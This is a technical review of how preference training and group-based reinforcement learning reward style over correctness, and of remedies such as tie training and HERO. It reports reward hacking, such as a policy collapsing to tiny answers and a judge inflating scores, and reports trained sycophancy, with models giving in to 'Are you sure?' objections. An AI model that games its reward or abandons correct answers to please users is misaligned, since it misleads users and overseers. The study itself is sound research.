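Much of the contrast between the two projects comes from how the responses within each pair differed. Lee and colleagues drew both solutions from the same model. The solutions might differ in method, such as factoring an equation or substituting values, or in whether they checked the result, but none of these habits would win consistently unless the researchers used a rule that favoured it. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's data, the winner was always written in one style and the loser in another. This made the average style difference as large as it could be, and the model could lower its loss on every pair by learning it.

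Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, isolated this effect with a single style feature, the number of bold section headings. They built responses with controlled numbers of headings and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs of them with DPO. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings after training |
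|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

When the model was trained with DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings, its use of headings changed little. When the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model learned to add headings and went far beyond the examples, turning nearly every word into a heading. By contrast, fine-tuning the model to imitate the three-heading responses lowered its average to 4.4 headings.

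The same group also tested responses that differed in overall quality. They paired answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with answers from its 3-billion-parameter sibling and trained the larger model on the pairs. Training it to prefer its own answers raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, and training it to prefer the weaker model's answers lowered the average to 63.2. The changes are small, but it mattered which answer was labeled as preferred, unlike in the work of Lee and colleagues, where it barely did. Answers from two different models differ in a consistent way that the labels can reflect, which is mostly not true of two samples from one model.

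Some cases fall in between. In the Cambridge team's translation experiment, where one model produced both versions in a tied pair, adding such pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance by only half a point. *ChainPrune* describes pairs of correct solutions that differ consistently, because the preferred one always has the shorter chain of reasoning. It analyses a decline in reasoning performance when DPO, or a variant called SimPO, is used on such pairs. In one example pair, both solutions to an exponential equation apply the same mathematical steps.

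The amount of training also differed. Lee and colleagues used about one fifteenth as many pairs as Yamamoto and Kawahara, and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$, one twentieth of the rate at which DPO did the most damage on QuALITY. When Yamamoto and Kawahara lowered their rate to $2.5\times10^{-7}$, ordinary DPO scored between 56.27% and 56.53%, about the same as before training. A fixed style difference may therefore do little harm in a short run or at a low learning rate. Separating the effect of the style difference from that of the amount of training would require training on Lee and colleagues' both-correct pairs twice with the same settings, once with random labels and once with a rule such as always preferring the shorter solution.

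### Which internal features preference training changes

The evidence so far comes from what models write. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) examined what preference training changes inside a model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, often with a recognisable meaning such as "list formatting" or "flattery". They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used UltraFeedback pairs to train a small add-on that could only turn these features up or down at one layer. The training method, SimPO, needs no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

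The researchers then had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. Style features covered punctuation, list formatting and the like, and alignment features covered concepts such as honesty and safety. Training raised the style features' share of active features from 19% to about 50% in the 2-billion-parameter model and from 12% to about 42% in the larger one. The share of alignment features roughly halved in both.

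A feature can be active without contributing much, so they also cancelled the add-on's changes to one category at a time and measured the training loss again. In the smaller model, cancelling the style changes undid 58% of the improvement in the loss, and cancelling the alignment changes undid 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%.

This is good evidence that changing style is an effective way to fit UltraFeedback's labels. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from equally correct pairs, because the researchers did not sort the pairs by correctness, and better answers may also have better formatting. When they trained a new add-on that couldn't change the style features, the larger model still fit the labels almost as well, with a loss of 2.62 compared with the original 2.46. The smaller model fit them much less well, with a loss of 3.90 compared with 2.58, but it scored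 4 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, than it did when the add-on could change those features.

The add-on also wrecked the models' writing, so it is an imperfect stand-in for normal training. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and blocking the style features raised it to only 5.6%. The model also no longer solved any GSM8K problems, while a version of it that SimPO's developers had fully fine-tuned solved 78%. The preference for style may be real, but its size in this experiment may partly reflect the restricted form of training.

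### Differences that no single pair reveals

Chosen and rejected responses can differ in a consistent way that isn't visible in any single pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example in the training of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. In half of its preference pairs, the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

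The researchers asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. When they retrained it on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%, but the model's general accuracy also fell.

The pairs contain almost nothing that looks like giving in to a user. A judge model labeled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's views. When only one response endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. But Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned this difference from text unrelated to it. After training, OLMo 3 gave in more often than Qwen3-32B, the model it learned to prefer, and its use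 of headings had followed the same pattern.

These pairs aren't equally correct, because the smaller Qwen model makes many more mistakes. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect would remain if both responses had to be correct. But across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates, which suggests that general quality doesn't fully explain the effect. A correctness check alone would not remove this kind of difference, because it lies in how the teachers write rather than in whether their answers are right.

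Removing the worst examples didn't lower the rate either, even when Blank and colleagues discarded 60,000 pairs using a method that had reduced another unwanted behaviour. Varying the source of the responses helped more. Another large part of OLMo 3's data contains responses from 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, and training on that part alone raised the rate to only 21%.

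## What a policy learns when every sampled answer is correct

A reward model affects users only through the policy that a developer trains on its scores. Many developers now use group-based reinforcement learning, in which the policy answers each prompt several times and learns from how the answers' scores compare. If all the answers are correct, any difference in score must come from their presentation. A common way of scaling the scores can then make a tiny difference affect training as much as a large one.

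### Scoring a group of answers

The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy samples $G$ answers, often eight, and a verifier or reward model gives each a score $r_i$. Training then subtracts the group's mean score $\bar r$ and divides by its standard deviation $s$ to get each answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, the advantage applies to every token, so the update reinforces headings and arithmetic alike. The group mean estimates how well the policy usually does on the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) justifies the division as putting prompts with different reward ranges on the same scale.

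Suppose the policy solves the pencil problem correctly eight times, with four answers like A and four like B. A verifier scores all of them 1. A reward model that slightly favours headings scores the plain answers 2.00 and the ones with headings 2.02. The table compares these scores with those for a harder problem on which the policy gets four answers right.

| Group of eight | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages | Without the division |
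|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, verifier | Eight at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All correct, reward model | Four at 2.00, four at 2.02 | 0.01 | −1 and +1 | −0.01 and +0.01 |
| Half correct, verifier | Four at 0, four at 1 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 | −0.5 and +0.5 |

When every answer in the group is correct, the verifier's scores give the policy no training signal. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The reward model's scores move the policy towards using headings as strongly as the verifier's scores move it towards correct answers on the harder problem.

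In this example, the size of the preference does not affect the advantages. A reward gap of 0.02, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 50.5% for headings, gives advantages of −1 and +1. The fitted style weight of 0.85 from the earlier dataset, where headings won 70% of comparisons, would give the same advantages. Halving the style weight with better labels or margins would therefore not change the advantages in such a group.

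Real scores also vary for other reasons, which dilutes a weak preference. If this other variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average advantage of an answer with headings falls to about 0.1 for a gap of 0.02, but only to 0.97 for a gap of 0.85. With two answers per prompt there is no such protection because, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

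Wrong answers in the group weaken the preference much more. Suppose the reward is the verifier's score plus 0.02 for headings, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones have headings. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 0.5, so headings raise an answer's advantage by 0.04, compared with 2 when all eight answers are correct.

All-correct groups become common as a policy improves. If all prompts are equally hard and the policy is right 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only correct answers. If it is right 99% of the time, 92% do. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a verifier and found that the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. That share also includes answers from groups in which every answer was wrong.

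### Leaving out the division

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two variants that treat these groups differently. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups in which every answer has the same reward.

Without the division, the push towards headings in the example is 50 times weaker than the push towards right answers, but in an all-correct group only a penalty for drifting from the reference model opposes it. With the usual penalty and $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds of headings by $e^{0.02/0.1} \approx 1.22$, so a policy that used headings half of the time would end up using them 55% of the time. With the division, the advantages of answers with and without headings always differ by at least 2, so the same penalty would allow the odds to grow by a factor of at least $e^{20}$, and practically every answer would have headings.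 If a developer sets the penalty to zero, as Tan and colleagues did, omitting the division only slows the drift.

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) tests how much the division matters when the reward includes a small presentation term. Yu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. The model started at about 71.5% accuracy, and each run lasted 40 steps.

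| Method | Groups ignored | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 8.0% |
| GRPO | Those with equal total rewards | 4.0% |
| GRPO | Those with equal correctness | 75.4% |
| Dr. GRPO | None | 71.8% |

The GRPO figures average four runs, and the Dr. GRPO figure comes from one. In the runs that collapsed, answers shrank to about 3 to 18 tokens. Yu traces this to groups in which every answer was wrong and the shortest one scored best. In a typical group like this, advantages were about ±1.4 with the division and ±0.12 without it.

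Reducing the penalty to 0.1 did not prevent the collapse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) explains why in its analysis of all-wrong groups, where the division amplifies even tiny differences to full size. The same algebra applies when every answer is right, but Yu's experiment doesn't isolate that case because the filter on correctness also ignored all-correct groups. The harm also depended on the feature. Rewarding longer wrong answers, or wrong answers in the expected format, caused no collapse, probably because neither prevents the model from finishing its work.

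The second row of the table shows a risk in modifying DAPO's filter. The published filter checks correctness, so it drops all-correct groups regardless of style. If a developer sets it to check the total reward instead, a style score keeps nearly all of these groups in training.

Omitting the division matters much less when the only reward comes from a verifier. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found no difference beyond the variation between seeds in a small GSM8K test. We would expect this, because an all-correct group then doesn't update the policy, with or without the division.

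Another proposal, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), addresses image generation, where reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores. Dividing by the very small standard deviation of those scores produces what the paper calls an "illusory advantage". With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares every pair of images in a group and uses the share of comparisons each image wins as its reward.

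Win rates should reduce the effect of random noise in the scores, but I don't think they would help with a consistent preference for headings. If the judge always prefers headings, the four answers like B win 79% of their comparisons on average and the four like A win 21%. Each answer's deviation from the mean is then 0.29 instead of 0.01, even without the division.

### How far reward models separate right answers

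The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 is the most direct test of whether reward models score equally correct answers differently. Malik and colleagues wrote its prompts with help from AI models and checked the answers by hand. To pass, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread in scores among the right answers.

Suppose a reward model scores answers to "Name a color of the rainbow", giving the seven right answers scores from 4.0 to 5.0 and the best wrong answer 2.5. The model passes because the gap of 1.5 between the lowest-scoring right answer and the best wrong answer is larger than the spread of 1.0 among the right answers.

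Among the 21 leading models in the 2025 results, Ties scores ranged from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, to 90.6 for LMUnit-llama3.1-70b. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score, scored 81.2 on Ties. Within a model family, larger models tended to score higher. For example, Malik and colleagues' reward models scored 76.4 with 8 billion parameters and 88.3 with 70 billion.

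Overall RewardBench 2 scores are a weak measure of performance on Ties because they average it with five other subsets, so a 12-point change in Ties moves the overall score by only 2 points. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares recent and older reward models by their overall scores, so it doesn't show whether the treatment of equally correct answers has improved since 2025.

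Their model may behave differently in an all-correct group. It draws several possible rewards for each answer and averages them, and the spread of the draws indicates how uncertain the reward is. A developer could use that spread to ignore differences as small as 0.02. Without such a rule, the sampling could make the problem worse by adding noise to the rewards. If single draws had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 16 draws would still have a standard deviation of 0.05, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would amplify that noise too.

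Malik and colleagues compare the gap with the spread so that reinforcement learning pushes harder towards correctness than towards less variety among correct answers. This works when a group contains wrong answers, or when the method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It doesn't help under standard GRPO when every answer in the group is correct. If four answers are "red" at 5.0 and four are "green" at 4.0, the red answers get an advantage of +1 and the green ones −1, even though the reward model passes the test.

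The Ties prompts also mostly test which right answer a model gives, such as red or green, and not how it presents the answer.

### Testing style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) covers presentation more directly. It uses right and wrong responses to 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o prepared each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. The benchmark compares each right version with each wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in "normal" ones the styles match, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

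| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average among nearly 40 models, but it did worse than chance when style favoured the wrong answer. Its accuracy in those cases was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in coding. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern, which suggests that it scores the plainer version higher.

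Every RM-Bench comparison pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so the benchmark doesn't measure preferences between two correct answers. We can estimate them roughly by converting the Skywork model's accuracies to the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model. Its normal accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 in favour of the right answer. Giving just one of the answers the more elaborate style shifts the gap towards that answer by about 1.1 on average. Elaborate style therefore raised this model's scores about as much as correctness did. The estimate pools four very different kinds of prompt. The concise versions are also summaries, so some of the preference may be for content or working that they leave out.

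A reward model can score a correct answer barely higher than a wrong one. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, for example, gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which made the sentence wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong sentence then raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

Liu and colleagues also examined four existing reward models and the policies that other researchers had trained with them. The reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat produced policies whose benchmark results depended less on length and formatting. We would expect this direction, but four models are too few to establish a precise relationship.

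A researcher could answer the question about correct pairs from the benchmark's data just by comparing the scores of the three correct versions of each response.

### How formatting grew during optimisation

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) measured how a policy responds to a reward for formatting. The experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, so the results are for models from two years ago.

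They removed every response with bold text or lists from a set of about 70,000 preference pairs, then added a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted response chosen. Adding list pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. A reward model trained with both bold and list pairs added chose bold text 83.0% of the time and lists 80.0%.

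The researchers then used that reward model to train a policy in three ways. Offline DPO labels responses from the starting policy once. Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three rounds and samples new responses from the current policy in each. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, also samples from the current policy.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | GSM8K accuracy |
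|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% |

Both versions of DPO used the same number of prompts, but iterative DPO increased bold text far more. Once the policy uses some bold text, more of its new samples contain bold text that the reward model can favor, so the next round starts with more of it. Each DPO pair also consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of five responses, which selects for differences in style when all five are about equally good.

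The iterative policy did not become less accurate at mathematics, so formatting can increase a lot without a loss of accuracy. The researchers did not check whether the general responses were correct. They planted the preference deliberately, but they also found cases they had not planted. In one, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow. It preferred the more rigorous one, but switched to the other after the researchers put parts of it in bold.

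Tan and colleagues ran a newer test specifically on correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the usual verifier reward plus a second advantage based on length, calculated only among the correct answers in each group. Accuracy on competition problems from OlympiadBench peaked at 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. In their main experiment, GRPO with the verifier alone also declined late in training, from 46.3% to 43.0%, so the length advantage probably explains only part of the fall. When they calculated the length advantage over all the answers, right and wrong, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

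Random scores among correct answers also did worse than plain GRPO. They add noise to each update, and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes that noise as large as a useful signal. Random labels on preference pairs, by contrast, can reduce a reward for style, because the preference loss pulls the score gap back towards zero, which GRPO does not do.

### Bounding the reward model's scores

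A developer can let a verifier decide which answers are right and use a reward model only to rank answers within the right and wrong groups. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. It stretches or compresses the reward model's scores so that wrong answers receive between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ and right answers receive between $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$. With both limits at 0.05, as in their main setting for easily checked problems, the best wrong answer gets 0.05 and the worst right answer gets 0.95. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty for drift.)

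They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers and tested it on two groups of benchmarks:

| Reward | Easily checked problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Adding the two scores without the limits worked less well, reaching at most 58.7% on the easily checked problems. Relying on the reward model alone was risky when answers were hard to check. In one such run, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 30 in 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to below 20%.

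HERO's limits work as intended in a mixed group. If half of the answers are right and headings decide the order within each half, headings change the advantage by 0.2, compared with 2 for correctness. In an all-correct group, the limits have no effect if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. HERO rescales scores of 2.00 and 2.02 to 0.95 and 1.05, and the division then turns them into advantages of −1 and +1. Even without the division, the rescaling makes the gap five times as large.

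HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The division would cancel this weight too. Tao and colleagues report that the weight adds 1.2 points on easily checked problems. That gain must be due to chance unless their version of GRPO omits the division.

Much of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking wrong answers. Grading only those, while giving every right answer the same reward, raised the average score on easily checked problems from 59.4% to 61.4%, close to the full method's 62.0%. This helps partly because verifiers reject some right answers, and a reward model can give those partial credit. The strictest verifier tested recognised only 10.1% of correct answers to hard-to-check problems.

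### Scoring the reasoning of correct answers

Tan and colleagues' method, PAPO, replaces the general reward model with GPT-OSS-20B, which gives each correct answer 1 if its reasoning is fully correct, 0.5 if it has minor issues and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. PAPO calculates one advantage from correctness across the whole group and another from the reasoning scores of the correct answers alone, then adds the two. Solution D, which reaches 3 pencils through meaningless subtraction, would get a lower advantage than A.

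On OlympiadBench, the methods reached these peaks with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.3% |
| Correctness multiplied by the reasoning score | 46.7% |
| Reasoning advantage calculated over all answers | 49.6% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

PAPO beat its baseline in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks. With the reasoning score alone, answers grew longer and accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps as the judge gave nearly everything full marks. The judge had been fairly reliable on the untrained model's answers, matching the majority of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 correct answers.

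The PAPO paper's own comparison casts doubt on its claim that much of the gain comes from all-correct groups, where a verifier gives no signal. In these groups, multiplying the reasoning score by 1 leaves it unchanged, so the multiplied reward and PAPO produce exactly the same advantages. Yet the multiplied reward gained only 0.4 points over correctness alone. PAPO's further 4.6 points must come mainly from mixed groups, where it gives differences in reasoning more weight, or from an interaction between the two kinds of group.

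In PAPO, the reasoning score can affect a right answer's advantage more than correctness does. Suppose seven of eight answers are right and the judge finds a minor issue in one of the right answers. Its advantage is 0.38 for being correct minus 2.45 for the issue, or about −2.1. The wrong answer gets −2.6, so training discourages the two almost equally. A right answer can even rank below a wrong one in groups of 16, though not in groups of eight. If 12 of the 16 answers are right and one of those has a minor issue, that answer gets −2.7 and the wrong ones get −1.7. This is tolerable if the judge detects real flaws, but a judge that favors headings would penalize a plain correct answer in the same way.

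### Whether to reward differences among correct answers

The best argument for comparing correct answers is that they aren't always equally good. A verifier can't distinguish A from D, so GRPO reinforces the faulty reasoning along with the sound. PAPO's results suggest that penalising such flaws also helps the model solve new problems. Among problems that both models solved, the PAPO model's answers included explicit checks 47.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on correctness alone. Those checks could make the model a better tutor even if it solved no more problems.

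Presentation can change even without a reward for it. In groups with both correct and incorrect answers, the advantage applies to the whole answer, so if the correct answers happen to have more headings than the incorrect ones, a verifier's reward will teach the policy to use headings.

A general reward model may add little to an all-correct group beyond its own preferences, because there are no wrong answers for it to identify. The usual division by the group's standard deviation also hides how weak those preferences were. Developers can instead replace these groups by sampling new prompts, as DAPO does, which in Yu's experiment required about 1.7 times as many batches of answers. Replacement may not capture all of the benefit of scoring these groups, though, since adding PAPO's reasoning score to DAPO raised Qwen3-4B's OlympiadBench accuracy from 55.0% to 61.1%.

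I think the sensible default is to give no reward in all-correct groups unless the developer can say which quality the score should reward and check that the score measures it. The reasoning score meets that standard reasonably well on mathematics, though its benefit within all-correct groups is unproven even there, and a general preference score usually doesn't meet it. A developer who wants readable answers can still add a small bonus for them, but should omit the division and keep a penalty for drift, so that a slight preference has only a small effect.

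## Using equal-value pairs to remove the reward for style

A developer who doesn't want a reward for headings can also remove it earlier, in the preference data. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, which contains the theorem on why preference training rewards style, proposes a method called tie training. It has two steps:

1. Collect pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in style.
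2. Give these pairs balanced labels and add them to the ordinary preference pairs.

The training loss stays the same. Moya and colleagues call the added pairs ties because the two responses in each pair have equal value, whether or not an annotator has declared a tie. The developer can pick the winner of each pair by coin flip or include the pair twice with opposite labels.

Suppose the reward model scores response B two points above response A. A label for B widens this gap with a gradient of size 0.12, and a label for A narrows it with a gradient of size 0.88. If the two labels are equally likely, the average gradient narrows the gap and has size 0.38. The labels don't cancel out, because the logistic loss has a larger gradient when the label disagrees with the model's ranking.

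The next table compares this with keeping the label of an annotator who chose B for its headings. Positive numbers increase B's advantage.

| B's current advantage | Label for B kept | Label chosen at random (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.23 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.48 |

Over a whole dataset, random labels can also do more than discarding the pairs. Take the earlier case in which the model misses one fifth of the mistakes and correct responses have headings in 75% of the mixed pairs. Suppose that half of the pairs are both-correct and that headings win 70% of them. After training to convergence, the two-feature model has these weights:

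| Treatment of both-correct pairs | Style weight | Predicted win rate for headings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the labels | 0.89 | 71% |
| Discard the pairs | 1.10 | 75% |
| Relabel at random | 0.17 | 54% |

Discarding the equally correct pairs produces the largest reward for headings here. The remaining pairs each have one correct and one incorrect response, and when the reward model fails to detect the error, headings are the best predictor of which response was preferred.

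### How much of the style weight remains

Moya and colleagues derive a limit on how much of the style weight can survive. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and let $v$ be the variance of the style differences in the ties divided by their variance in the ordinary pairs. The fraction of the style weight that remains is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,v}.$$

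With 75% ordinary pairs and a variance ratio of 5, this is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75+0.25\times 5}=0.375,$$

so at most 37.5% of the style weight remains. A ratio of 5 could arise if only one in five ordinary pairs differed in headings but every tie did. If the ties differed in style no more than ordinary pairs, the ratio would be 1 and the same number of ties would leave up to 75%. The choice of ties can therefore matter as much as their number.

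The formula assumes a log-linear policy, small score gaps and style features that vary equally and independently. It also requires stability, meaning that adding ties must not strengthen the remaining push towards style. The two-feature model always meets this condition, and its exact fraction never exceeds the limit. For example, if correctness predicts half of the variation in style, only 23% of the weight remains instead of 37.5%.

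In simulations with five core and five spurious features, the measured reduction followed the formula. Ties also improved the core weights, even though the two responses in a tie had the same core features. Ties reduce the style weight, so the core weights no longer have to compensate for it. As the share of ties grew, the core weights moved about 80% of the way to the values they would have had without style features in the data.

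### Tests on synthetic preferences

Moya and colleagues then tested a small neural network, to which the formula doesn't strictly apply. They generated core and spurious features from a hidden quality score and scrambled them with a fixed random network, so the two kinds were not separate in the model's input. In the hardest test, they reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality.

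Without ties, the model was right about 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with enough training pairs. However, the model still relied considerably on the spurious features. It was about 45 percentage points more accurate when those features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it, compared with 70 points without ties.

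The next experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose the better of two hotels. A formula computed each hotel's quality from its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Surface details such as the street number, lobby size and building age had no effect on quality but correlated with it at 0.99 in the training data.

The researchers used 5,000 ordinary pairs and added ties until they made up 30% of the total. In an informative tie, two hotels of nearly equal quality had very different surface details, and a coin flip decided which hotel got the attractive ones. In an uninformative tie, the surface details followed the small difference in quality, so the two hotels' details were similar.

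| Ties added | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie helped, and they barely hurt performance in the original conditions. The extra training data from ties can't explain the whole gain, because the uninformative ties added just as many pairs and helped less. In a separate comparison over five seeds, accuracy with the correlation reversed rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22.3 points when they made up half.

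All of these preferences are synthetic, and the formula gave the surface details no value. The experiments show that tie training can remove a preference that is wrong by construction, but they don't test it on natural preference data, where people may value some of the style differences and nobody knows the true quality of each response.

### Choosing which ties to add

If the reward model already scores A and B equally, training on them as a tie changes nothing on average, however different they look. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues use this fact to choose ties. They train a first model on the ordinary pairs and use it to rank a pool of candidate ties. They then train a second model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the highest-ranked ties.

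The ranking that takes less compute uses the size of the score gap, which requires only running the model on each response. If style varies among ties in the same pattern as among ordinary pairs, the expected benefit of a tie with gap $g$ is proportional to $g\tanh(g/2)$. A tie with a gap of 2 should then help about 3.3 times as much as one with a gap of 1.

The other ranking uses influence, an estimate of how much adding a tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on style. This takes more computation, but it accounts for the direction of the change. Suppose a model adds 2 points for headings and subtracts 0.5 for emojis, so it scores a response with both 1.5 points above an equally good response with neither. Training on this tie lowers both weights, which weakens the reward for headings but strengthens the penalty for emojis. The score gap alone can't show whether the tie would reduce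 overall reliance on style.

The researchers tested both rankings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. One task was a new version of the hotel problem. For the other, they inserted blue diamond emojis into real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, usually putting more in the safe response. Each emoji tie paired a safe response containing emojis with the same response without them.

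Without ties, the hotel model was right 30.5% of the time when the correlation was reversed and 73.4% when it was removed. The table shows the results with ties.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed | Hotels, removed | Emojis, reversed | Emojis, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

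The "removed" columns help check whether the model had just learned to penalize emojis. Such a model would do well when the correlation was reversed, but not when emojis carried no information. Accuracy rose in both tests, and the model's scores for equally good hotels moved closer together. The typical gap between them fell from about 5.2 without ties to 2.3 with 500 random ties and 1.2 with the 500 largest-gap ties.

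Ranking ties by influence worked about as well as ranking them by gap on hotels and slightly worse on emojis, so the extra computation brought little benefit. Using all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy under the original emoji correlation from 96.1% to 92.6%, which is unsurprising because emojis did predict the winner there. The researchers repeated the tests once with the larger Qwen3-4B. On hotels with the correlation reversed, accuracy was 62.6% with the 500 largest-gap ties and 27.2% with 500 random ones.

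The researchers also tried adding ties to a model that had already finished preference training. With the 100 largest-gap ties, this model reached 67.3% accuracy on reversed hotels, compared with 55.9% for a newly trained model. With all 2,000 ties, it reached 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for the newly trained model. The typical gap between equally good hotels stayed above 5 however many ties they added, so the gain in accuracy did not mean that the model had stopped using the surface details.

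Selecting the pairs with the largest reward gaps could be risky with natural data. These experiments built each tie by changing only details that didn't matter, but in a real pool, a large gap could also mean that one response contains a mistake that the reward model penalised and the labeller missed. If 50 of 1,000 supposed ties contain such a mistake, all 50 could end up among the 100 largest gaps. Training on them with balanced labels would teach the model not to penalise those mistakes, so a developer should recheck the selected pairs for correctness first.

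### Pairing responses with an unrelated prompt

An older method avoids having to find equally good answers. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) combined a prompt with two responses written for other prompts and labelled the two responses a tie. They call these neutral pairs. For example, A and B could be used as responses to a question about who wrote *Hamlet*. Neither answers it, so a reward model that still prefers B is probably responding to something like its headings.

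They also added pairs in which a response to the right prompt beats a response to another prompt. Each ordinary pair yielded eight of these and six neutral pairs. To save computation, they scored a random half of the additions with an ordinary reward model and kept only those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. For a neutral pair, this means the model predicted at least a 70% chance that one response would win. Like the later ranking by score gap, the filter drops ties that the model already scores as nearly equal. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

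| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

The improvement carried over to a policy trained with DPO. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its average response became about 29% shorter.

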